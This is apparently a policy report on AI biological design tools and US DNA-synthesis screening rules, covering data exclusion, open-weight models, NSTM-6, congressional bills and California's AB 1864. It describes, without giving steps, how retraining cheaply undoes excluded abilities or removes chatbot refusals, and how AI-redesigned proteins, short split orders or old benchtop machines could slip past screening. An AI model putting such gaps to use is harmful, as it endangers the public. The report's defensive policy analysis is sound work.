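Maiwald and colleagues dealt with that problem by training pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins and one without, at five sizes. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations, but 99 per cent as much on non-viral proteins.

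But further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all the lost performance. The computing cost less than $80, even for the largest model. This cost rose with model size, so excluding data might protect a much larger model better. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, but most protein data is public.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, ESM-2, which is relatively weak on viruses. They scored the models' predictions about viral proteins, and no accepted method exists for converting those scores into a risk of harm.

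Excluding data still seems worthwhile, because it has little effect on other research and means that people need extra effort to get the missing abilities. It mostly holds back users who don't know how to retrain a model, and that group may be shrinking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI systems may help users restore abilities that developers removed.

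### Controls on data

Another option is to restrict the data needed to reteach a model what its developers left out, and the experiments on this are more encouraging. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the model got worse at those families and did not make up the loss by learning from the others. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 could apply new training to closely related species but had much more trouble with more distant relatives. Withholding data on a single species would therefore achieve little, and controls would have to cover whole groups of related viruses.

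Such controls can't take back data that is already public. They would matter most for new measurements that link changes in a virus to how it spreads or evades immunity, the kind of data that Hopkins worried about in the AI Action Plan.

In 2023, the government began working on how to check whether federal data could help someone develop weapons, including by training an AI model. Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) gave officials 270 days to write guidelines for these checks, and agencies then had 180 days to review their data. If officials took the full 270 days, the agencies' deadline was 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

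*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a second report from the Belfer Center, proposes a federal office to oversee biological data and tighter limits on access to the most sensitive datasets. It also recommends that AI developers disclose more about the biological data they train on. Disclosure would take little effort for academic developers, who often describe their data already, and it would help officials find models trained on sensitive material.

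S. 4069, the Senate bill on standards for biological datasets, is narrower. Common standards could make sensitive data easier to label, but they would also make biological data in general more useful for training, so the bill would not necessarily reduce the risk.

### Managed access and voluntary commitments

Developers could also keep the parameters private and let approved scientists use the model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published a framework for this. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* summarises it as risk levels, tiers of access and ways to verify that users are legitimate. Harmless tools could stay open to everyone, while users of riskier ones would have to show who they are and why they need them.

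This would be a major change for the field, because few of its models are available only through a controlled interface. A university laboratory would have to pay for servers and vet users, possibly for years after the students who built the model had left. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that might make this easier. Developers confine sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then remove that part from the public version and keep the full version for trusted users.

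In March 2024, a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to help evaluate the risks of AI systems, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The last promise is the most concrete, and it applies at the point where a design becomes a physical object. No outside body checks whether signatories keep these promises.

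Evo 2's developers cited these commitments as their reason for assessing its risks before release. Few other developers seem to have followed the commitments. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5 per cent of the models in its database, all released after the commitments appeared. Frontier language models account for 60 per cent of those assessments, which leaves about a dozen specialised models. Some developers may have assessed their models without documenting it, but undocumented assessments give outsiders little reassurance.

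### Government tests of biological models

CSIS proposes that CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. CAISI would draw on specialists in the TRAINS Taskforce and on other countries' AI safety institutes. CSIS also wants Congress to give NIST and CAISI enough money to carry out their responsibilities.

CAISI's budget is too small to test all 1,196 models, but it could start with the 13 that RAND and its partner rated Red. RAND is now building a regularly updated version of the index, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate a tool's risk before release.

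Testing these models in time to influence their release would be harder, because academic developers would need to come forward early and the centre has less to offer them than it offers a large company. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose federal rules that would make pre-release testing compulsory for high-risk systems. The rules would apply to models above set levels of computing power and biological capability, and would offer incentives such as tax credits and some protection from lawsuits. A capability level could cover a small but dangerous model that a computing limit misses, though someone would still have to decide which small models to test.

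### The scientists' case for openness

Developers have good reasons to publish these models. Brixi and colleagues argue that full release lets other researchers examine a model, reproduce the results and build on them. Stanford Engineering's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* reports that researchers around the world downloaded Evo 2 and gave feedback that helped its development. According to CSIS, Evo 2 predicts with about 90 per cent accuracy whether mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer are benign or possibly harmful. A hospital laboratory can run that kind of analysis on its own computers, without sending patients' data to a company.

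Releasing a model openly also saves other developers work. Of the 253 models in Epoch AI's database that developers adapted from an existing model, 58 started from ESM-2. Many of their developers probably could not have afforded to train such a model themselves.

There is also a safety argument for open weights. Having Evo 2's parameters allowed Wei and colleagues to discover that its protection was weak. If the Arc Institute had offered the model only through a website, outsiders would have had to trust its claim that the exclusion worked. But they also could not have retrained the model in this way while its parameters stayed secure.

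These arguments are strongest for models that know little about dangerous viruses, which is most of them. They are weaker for a tool that is very good at predicting how a pathogen might evade immunity. Vaccine researchers would benefit from such a tool, but they are far fewer than biologists in general, so vetting them would be more practical.

### Open-weight chatbots

General-purpose open-weight models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with a copy can remove those refusals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that further training has already restored such models' ability to give hazardous information about pandemic agents. Some models had few safeguards to begin with. According to CSIS, Anthropic's chief executive said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against dangerous biological information in his company's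 tests. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but CSIS also cites other evaluations that found the model's safeguards easier to get around than those of Western rivals.

Leaving hazardous material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model in which undoing the exclusion took far more training than removing refusals usually does. They estimate that this training would still cost less than $100 for an attacker who had suitable data and knew how to use it.

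Open-weight models are also close behind closed models in biological knowledge. DeepSeek's R1, which came close to o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, became available to download in January 2025, three months before OpenAI released o3. GPT-5.5 ranked at or near the top of SecureBio's knowledge tests, which also covered leading open-weight models. This suggests that closed models still lead, but the ranking doesn't show by how many months. Maiwald and colleagues roughly estimate that open-weight models trail by "a few months" in potentially dangerous abilities in general. Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate for biology alone.

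Federal policy has so far favoured open models. Biden's order asked the Commerce Department to study their benefits and risks, and in July 2024 the department recommended that the government monitor them without restricting them. Trump's AI Action Plan encourages developers to release open models. The three state laws cover large developers that publish their models, but would be hard to enforce against a foreign company with little American business. Even with the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, the government could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

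The important decision about an open-weight model comes before release. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models by training one to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might. The altered model still performed worse than o3 and was at most slightly better than other open models, so OpenAI released the original. The test is sensible because it measures what the public will be able to do with a model once its safeguards are gone. But it compares each release with models that are already public, so the baseline shifts as new models come out. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

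## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Nobody can recall a biological AI model once people have downloaded it, but its designs are only text files until someone makes the molecules. Laboratories often pay a specialist company to do this. A scientist submits a sequence online, and the company makes the DNA or RNA and ships it. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes these companies as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists.

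Screening is useful because a supplier can examine an order in the same way whether the customer copied the sequence from a published paper, got it from a chatbot or generated it with an open-weight model at home. But DNA is only one of the things needed to make a pathogen, and people who are denied it may also lack others. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed to assemble pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, and that was one of several steps.

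### How suppliers check an order

Suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, working through the order in overlapping stretches called windows. An order of 1,000 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, contains 801 windows of 200 nucleotides or 951 windows of 50. The software can also translate the DNA into the protein it encodes and compare that, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

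The length of the window affects how many mistakes the software makes. A 200-nucleotide window can encode at most 66 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a 50-nucleotide window only 16. Shorter windows can detect smaller fragments of a dangerous gene, but they also produce more false alarms, because related organisms share a lot of DNA and a short fragment is harder to trace to a particular organism.

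A match leads to further inquiry, because vaccine developers and diagnostic laboratories have good reasons to order DNA from dangerous organisms. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Like vetting by AI developers, these checks should work better against lone individuals than against a state programme.

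Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Gammack points out that a supplier who skips it may win the order instead. Companies are asking for regulation here, which is unusual. Their reasons are partly commercial, since a rule that binds everyone would remove the advantage of their less careful competitors, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

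In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that a published sequence could be enough to recreate a virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and private groups. Private groups acted first, in the mid-2000s, by developing screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily.

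The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and received 22 responses from the public. HHS published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. It used a "best match" rule, under which software finds the known sequence most similar to the order and flags the order if that sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin.

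The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA companies and other organisations, had its own protocol for screening sequences and customers. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, its members had a person review the full list of similar sequences instead of relying on the top one. A reviewer could notice that the second-closest match was dangerous even though the closest was harmless. HHS acknowledged scientists' criticism of the best-match rule but said it would be difficult to write clear, consistent criteria for when an order needed a human reviewer. The federal rule was easier to apply consistently and examined orders at a finer resolution than the consortium did, but it could miss something that an experienced reviewer would catch.

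New guidance from HHS (2023) was more ambitious, though still voluntary. It said that screening should expand, as knowledge and methods improved, to cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, not only those from regulated organisms. It also asked suppliers to look for sequences designed to evade the lists and those with no best match in GenBank, a large public database. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary from the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, adds that the guidance called for records of every transfer of a sequence of concern. The guidance also recommended that makers of benchtop synthesizers check sequences before printing them and verify their customers.

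The White House released OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024 under Biden's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from companies that followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that this included research abroad funded by US agencies. The government was using its grants to influence suppliers it did not directly regulate.

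The framework's system for proving compliance was weak because suppliers could simply declare that they complied. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for example, attests on its *Sequence Screening* page that it follows the framework and promises to update the statement as soon as possible if that changes. There is no particular reason to doubt this company, but a careless competitor could post the same statement. Suppliers also chose their own screening software, although the framework required them to apply NIST standards to it where those existed.

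### The rules while the replacement was late

Parts of the 2024 framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework, with an August deadline.

In June 2025, Mackelprang, who directs security programmes at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, gave advice on the replacement in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025). The paper recommended that federally funded buyers use only suppliers that had passed a third-party assessment of their basic sequence screening by 1 January 2026. A month later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that Congress should put the requirement into law.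 It feared that "policy whiplash" between administrations would weaken suppliers' commercial reasons to invest in screening.

The August deadline passed without a replacement. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether it was considering tighter rules and what further legal authority it needed from Congress.

Accounts differ on what applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that the Trump administration "nixed" the Biden framework. The official notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says more mildly that agencies "will revise or replace" it and that an update will follow once there is a new one. NIH, the largest funder of biomedical research, chose to keep its existing DNA requirements until a new policy takes full effect. Most likely, the 2024 rules remained conditions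 on at least some grants, including NIH's, but the White House did not want to defend or update them. It is unclear how strictly other agencies applied them.

This uncertainty became a practical problem in October 2026, when a change in the framework fell due. Until then, a sequence of concern was one whose best match belonged to a federally regulated agent, unless an identical sequence also existed in an unregulated organism or toxin. Suppliers had to screen each window of 200 nucleotides, and could exempt a matching sequence that posed no known risk (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). From 13 October, according to Ram, they had to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they did, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list.

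If a customer orders a gene for a potent toxin from a bacterium that no federal list includes, the old definition would let the order through because the closest match is unregulated, but a definition based on function should catch it. A gene that a listed bacterium uses for ordinary metabolism would match a regulated organism even though it does nothing to cause disease. Screening for function is therefore a better test of danger in principle, but it is much harder because someone has to know or predict what each sequence does, and scientists do not know the function of every gene.

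The government had promised guidance on how to apply the new definition, but Ram reported on 2 October that the guidance had still not appeared. Suppliers that took the deadline seriously therefore had to decide for themselves which functions counted as dangerous. The White House released a new policy 23 days after the deadline.

### The policy of November 2026

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, also known as NSTM-6, is dated 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives a detailed account of its requirements. The main differences from the 2024 framework are these:

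| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier screens orders | The supplier's own declaration | Certification, with screening tools that NIST has verified |
| Length | Each 200-nucleotide window, with changes due on 13 October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Sequences of concern | Best match to a regulated agent, moving to function on 13 October 2026 | A list and algorithm that NIST maintains |
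| Reports to the authorities | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |

Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The rule also covers subrecipients, such as a partner that receives part of a university's grant. As in 2024, the government relies on buyers to put pressure on suppliers.

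A supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. NIST will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list and algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern. Suppliers will no longer have to define a dangerous function themselves, which should solve the problem Ram described. NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers to test what they can detect.

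According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST already has a programme in which it works with outside organisations to improve screening standards and studies how to reduce the risks from AI design tools. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends building enforceable rules on NIST's benchmarks, which measure what screening systems can do and which she thinks are maturing.

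Suppliers must verify who their customers are, because checking only the sequence would not let them distinguish a vaccine laboratory from someone pretending to be one.

Verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers must separately report any concerns they cannot resolve, and NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures. These two routes make it harder for a supplier to keep quiet about a profitable customer. The FBI will probably also receive reports of many harmless orders and will need staff who can sort through them.

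Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. Screening takes place before an order ships, so old records are mainly useful after something has gone wrong. Investigators trying to find out who made an engineered pathogen could search them for earlier orders of the same sequence. The records could also help investigators clear an innocent laboratory.

Owners of benchtop synthesizers can make DNA themselves, which avoids the checks that outside suppliers run. Under the new policy, the machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some laboratories may need this because they cannot connect equipment to the internet for security reasons, but working offline also removes the easiest way to update the screening.

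Violators risk action under the False Claims Act, immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, as under the July policy on dangerous research. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases centrally.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, the last on 11 October 2027. The policy calls for a review at least every four years.

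### One order under the new rules

Suppose that in November 2027 a university team with an NIH grant is developing a vaccine for livestock. It needs a gene of 1,500 nucleotides that encodes a surface protein from a virus on the federal list of dangerous agents. The order should go roughly as follows:

1. The team chooses an Adherent Supplier. The university may have blocked payments to any other DNA company, since a mistake by one laboratory could affect grants across the campus.
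2. The supplier verifies the scientist's identity and connection to the university.
3. Because the order is longer than 50 nucleotides, the supplier runs it through a verified screener. The screener applies NIST's list and algorithm, and finds a match.
4. The screener reports the flagged order to the federal authorities.
5. The supplier investigates. It might ask for a description of the project, evidence of approval from the university's biosafety staff and the name of the person who will receive the DNA.
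6. If the answers make sense, the supplier can make the gene and ship it. If they do not, it reports the unresolved concern and presumably withholds the order.
7. The supplier keeps the records until at least November 2035.

If the team wanted to print the gene on a new benchtop machine instead, a verified screener would first have to authorise the machine. If a student bought the gene from an uncertified website, the university could lose federal money even though the project was harmless.

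The team in this example has done nothing wrong, but the authorities still receive a report about its order. An occasional report like this is tolerable if an official can quickly see that the supplier has resolved the matter. The system would work less well if thousands arrived with no indication of which ones deserved attention. NIST's procedures will therefore matter to investigators as well as suppliers.

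If the order had instead been for an AI-redesigned version of a known toxin, with the same function but a different sequence, the first two steps would be the same. Every later step would depend on whether the screener recognised the protein.

### AI-redesigned proteins

A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and evolution has produced many pairs of proteins with similar shapes but quite different sequences. AI models can now propose new sequences intended to keep a protein's shape and function, which is useful for developing drugs and industrial enzymes. Software that screens DNA orders for resemblance to known sequences may miss these new ones.

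A Microsoft-led team investigated this problem in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that, in computer tests, some AI-redesigned protein sequences evaded the software that suppliers use to screen orders. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

The researchers tested whether the redesigned proteins could evade the software, but not whether they would be dangerous. An attacker would also need the proteins to work, and a changed sequence may not fold properly, or may fold and do nothing. Making the proteins would have shown how many still worked, but it could also have created new toxins.

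The study is good evidence of a real weakness in the software, but much weaker evidence of how useful that weakness would have been to an attacker. It is also a good example of how to handle such a discovery, because the screening companies had time to correct the flaw before criminals could read about it. Security researchers often give software developers the same chance by telling them about a flaw before publishing it.

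But a correction covers only the designs testers thought to try. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST warns that AI could design new sequences of concern that current tools cannot detect. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless developers improve them again. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for DNA screening, so they have little reason to exaggerate its faults. One of them, Tessa Alexanian, spent several years building an open-source screening tool.

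Some AI designs are easier to recognise than others. The AI-designed viruses that kill bacteria, for example, closely resemble natural ones. Software based on resemblance would probably still flag a version of a listed human virus that stayed this close to the original. Individual proteins that a model has altered much more thoroughly are harder to recognise, and screening by function should help most with these.

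Methods for predicting function are likely to use AI. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing GPT-Rosalind for this purpose, and Sentinel Bio supports new algorithms intended to resist AI-assisted evasion. Defenders have one advantage because a supplier can run an improved screener on every later order, while an attacker often cannot tell whether a design will pass or trigger an alert to the FBI. This advantage lasts only if somebody keeps improving the software. Reviewing the policy every four years would be far too slow, so much depends on how often NIST updates the algorithm and repeats its tests.

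### What the new rules may miss

Biosecurity experts interviewed by *Science* cautiously welcomed the policy, according to a Chinese-language summary of the interviews (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse and is pleased that the government has at least started. Both have reservations, as does Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins.

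Esvelt's main technical concern is that an attacker could divide a dangerous sequence into many short pieces and order them from different suppliers. Suppliers do not have to screen orders of fewer than 50 nucleotides. Monrad and colleagues similarly conclude that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because of new ways to assemble DNA from short pieces. Gammack worries that AI could help someone divide a design into parts that each look harmless.

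This gap matters most for attackers with good laboratory skills, since a beginner who cannot assemble a few supplied pieces is unlikely to manage many small ones. Screening should still hold back people who need a supplier to deliver a finished gene. But if AI models get better at guiding people through assembly, as the analysis of the Active Site transcripts suggests they might, more people will be able to exploit the gap.

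Lowering the limit below 50 would help only up to a point. Biologists constantly order very short pieces of DNA for routine tests, and many of these pieces would match both dangerous and harmless organisms because they carry so little information. Comparing orders across suppliers would be more useful. The new reports to federal authorities allow some comparison, but only of orders that a screener has flagged. If every piece looks harmless, there may be nothing to report. The system for sharing data about suspicious customers that the AI Action Plan called for might help.

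Gronvall is concerned about benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own, because the requirement to refuse unauthorised jobs applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require them to. The problem should shrink as old equipment breaks down, but working machines are worth keeping, especially for someone who wants to avoid screening. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

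Gronvall also points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Someone who already has a sample of a virus or bacterium can modify it, possibly without ordering anything that looks suspicious. The Federal Select Agent Program does not cover every organism that could serve as a starting point. Sentinel Bio is setting up a programme on other parts of the supply chain, including live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories.

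These weaknesses limit what screening can achieve even if everyone follows the rules, and whether the rules work at all could depend on NIST's funding. Endy notes that NIST has a great deal to do in very little time and no certainty about money, and NTI quotes a clause making NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Almost every other requirement depends on those duties. Without standards, NIST cannot verify a screener, and without verified screeners no supplier can qualify. Agencies would then have to postpone the deadlines or leave scientists with nowhere to buy DNA. NIST could also approve screeners on time but be unable to afford to keep testing them against new AI designs, a failure that would be less visible.

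Esvelt expects the policy to add enormously to the workload of university biosafety officers, who are also preparing for the July policy on dangerous research. Because a whole institution can be penalised, some universities may add checks that the policy does not require. Keeping dangerous DNA away from attackers justifies a few extra forms, but if delays push scientists towards old benchtop machines or informal exchanges with colleagues, fewer orders will be screened.

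Esvelt hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers, including those without federal money, whom it does not cover.

No public results yet show how many dangerous orders the new system would stop. Monrad and colleagues propose useful measures of success for 2030. They want more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers to have trouble finding out which suppliers might let an order through. The last aim may conflict with certification, because scientists need to know which suppliers qualify, and attackers could use the same list to identify those that don't.

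Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Monrad and colleagues are more optimistic about screening and think better algorithms and shorter length limits can make it much stronger. But they accept that AI may one day make screening less reliable than they had hoped, and say they would then give it a lower priority.

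## DNA buyers and suppliers outside the federal rule

The November policy puts pressure on suppliers through customers who could lose federal funding. Start-ups backed by venture capital, laboratories funded by private foundations and hobbyists have no such funding, so they can buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. NTI points out that a supplier serving both kinds of customer may screen them all but is not required to. A supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to screen any of them.

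The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that about 75 per cent of life-science research had federal funding in late 2024. The other quarter falls outside the rule, and its share of DNA orders may be larger, since it includes companies that make drugs or enzymes. More importantly, few would-be attackers are likely to hold a federal grant, so the policy is least likely to cover the individuals and small groups that screening is best placed to stop. The policy protects against them only if the supplier they choose also wants federally funded customers and screens everyone in the same way.

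Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested ways to narrow the gap without a new law. Its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged the White House to apply the funding condition to whole organisations instead of single grants, and to extend it to fields such as biomanufacturing and agriculture. The policy partly does the first, since one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, but it still applies only to recipients of life-science funding.

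### What screening costs

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how much screening adds to the price of an order. The Center for Health Security calls the cost "modest", and ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points to low-cost screening tools.

Screening software probably costs a supplier less than the staff who follow up the orders it flags. Suppose a supplier takes 10,000 orders a month, the software flags 1 per cent of them and each flag takes two hours to resolve. Follow-up would then take 200 hours of skilled work a month, more than one full-time job, and 100 customers would have to wait. A competitor that doesn't screen orders can deliver faster and charge less.

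There is no public count of how many suppliers screen their orders. At an NTI panel that included James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, speakers said that some companies follow rigorous protocols, others take partial measures and some do not screen at all. Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, believes that the vast majority are "good actors". ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a summary of a Senate bill, cites tests in which several American companies shipped fragments of viruses on the federal list of dangerous agents to home addresses without asking questions. Such fragments are far from being working viruses, and the tests show that some suppliers are careless but not how many.

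Even a few careless suppliers matter, because an attacker needs only one. If Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 were met, 80 per cent of companies would screen orders and 90 per cent of those would recognise a dangerous one, so 72 per cent of all companies would catch it. Someone who approached three companies at random would still have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that missed it. This is presumably why Monrad and colleagues also want attackers to be unsure which suppliers are careless. Reporting refused orders is important too, because an attacker who is refused twice before succeeding has given the authorities two chances to notice.

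### Why suppliers ask for regulation

Suppliers want regulation to do more than stop careless competitors from undercutting them. Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" in which one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work. He also wants objective standards for judging customers, because staff must now decide for themselves whether someone has a good enough reason to order a dangerous sequence.

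*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) describes a similar problem with deciding which sequences to restrict. A cautious supplier may lose customers who think their order is harmless, while a permissive one may be penalised if the government later disagrees with its decision. Suppliers therefore have reason to oppose strict enforcement until they know which sequences they must restrict. Once a clear standard exists and most companies meet it, enforcement benefits those companies and mainly burdens the rest.

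In early June 2026, suppliers joined AI developers and scientists in an open letter calling for compulsory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Meta's chief AI officer. Leproust and Gammack signed for the DNA industry, and the biologists include Esvelt, Endy and Relman. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed.

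Under the letter's proposal, suppliers of DNA and makers of synthesis machines would have to check requests for sequences of concern, verify customers before shipping, and record orders and sequence data. The records would help investigators trace a threat that got past screening, even if no single order had looked suspicious. The signatories wanted Congress to act "this session", and suggested that states consider their own requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

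The letter's signatories conceded that the evidence on AI's present effect on biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but argued that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks about AI. The letter is more persuasive because its case doesn't depend on how much AI helps attackers. The AI executives' signatures are less telling than the suppliers', because compulsory DNA screening would cost AI companies almost nothing and would leave another industry to stop attackers their models might have helped. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for rules on themselves.

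### The bills in Congress

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a U.S. Senate bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to make screening compulsory. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that synthesize them, to people in the United States, regardless of where the customer's money comes from.

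Under the bill, Commerce would maintain a list of sequences of concern, and suppliers would have to screen orders for them and verify customers. Suppliers would also have to be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared system for detecting sequences that a buyer had split among several companies. Under the bill's wording, Commerce or an organisation it chooses "may" maintain this system, but no one is clearly required to set it up.

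Commerce would check compliance by arranging audits and red-teaming suppliers at random intervals, while NIST would develop standards and test the screening methods. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The attorney general could take violators to court, and the court could order them to stop and to pay up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for an organisation.

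S. 3741 sets no minimum period for keeping records. The regulations might still require some records, because auditors could hardly check past orders without them. But the open letter asked for a full record of orders and sequences, and the bill as introduced does not clearly require one.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, came much later. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) dates it 31 August and lists it as bipartisan. The bill's official title refers to nucleic acid synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce", which might mean it covers sales abroad, though Congress often uses this phrase simply to describe its own authority.

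NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to combine them. Its proposed version would keep several features of S. 3741, including binding rules from Commerce within a year and a review every two years. But it would go further in three ways:

- It would cover companies that resell DNA made by someone else, whereas S. 3741 refers to those that both synthesise and sell it.
- It would cover sales to foreign customers. Under S. 3741, an American supplier could screen its domestic orders and ignore the rest, unless other laws such as export controls applied.
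- It would authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. S. 3741 has NIST test screening methods in general and do research on predicting what a sequence does.

As of early December 2026, neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 appears to have left committee. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI is now aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

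A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), got further, going from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50. It covers best practices, guidelines and technical standards for managing the risks of engineering biology. Better standards would help suppliers that want to screen, but without enforcement, other suppliers can ignore them.

### California's law

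California Governor Newsom signed a screening bill, AB 1864, on 30 September 2026. The Assembly had approved the final text by 77 votes to 0, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021 (LegiScan, *Gene synthesis providers*, 2021). The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws without a special provision.

AB 1864 applies to suppliers and machine makers that produce in California or sell or deliver to customers there, regardless of who funds the customer. They must follow the 2024 federal screening framework and publicly attest that they do. Anything the framework says a supplier "should" do is compulsory under AB 1864.

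| | S. 3741 | AB 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | Signed |
| Companies covered | Those selling to people in the United States | Those producing in California, or selling or delivering there |
| Source of the rules | Commerce Department | The 2024 federal framework |
| Checks | Audits and random red-teaming | The company's own attestation |
| Records | No minimum period | As the 2024 framework prescribes |
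| Updates | At least every two years | Only when the Legislature amends the law |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for an individual, $750,000 for an organisation | $5,000 for each day of violation |

A supplier that violated the California law for 150 days could owe $750,000, as much as the federal maximum for an organisation. For a whole year, the total could reach $1.8 million. The law is weaker on detection because it provides for no audits or test orders, so the attorney general would have to learn in some other way that a company's attestation was false.

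The law adopts the framework as revised in September 2024 and excludes any later federal version unless the Legislature votes to adopt it. The White House replaced that framework five weeks after Newsom signed the law.

According to the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill authorized the state's Department of Public Health to regulate DNA synthesis, and Biocom California, an industry group, objected that the department lacked the expertise. The final law gives the department no such role, which resolves that objection but leaves nobody able to update the rules quickly.

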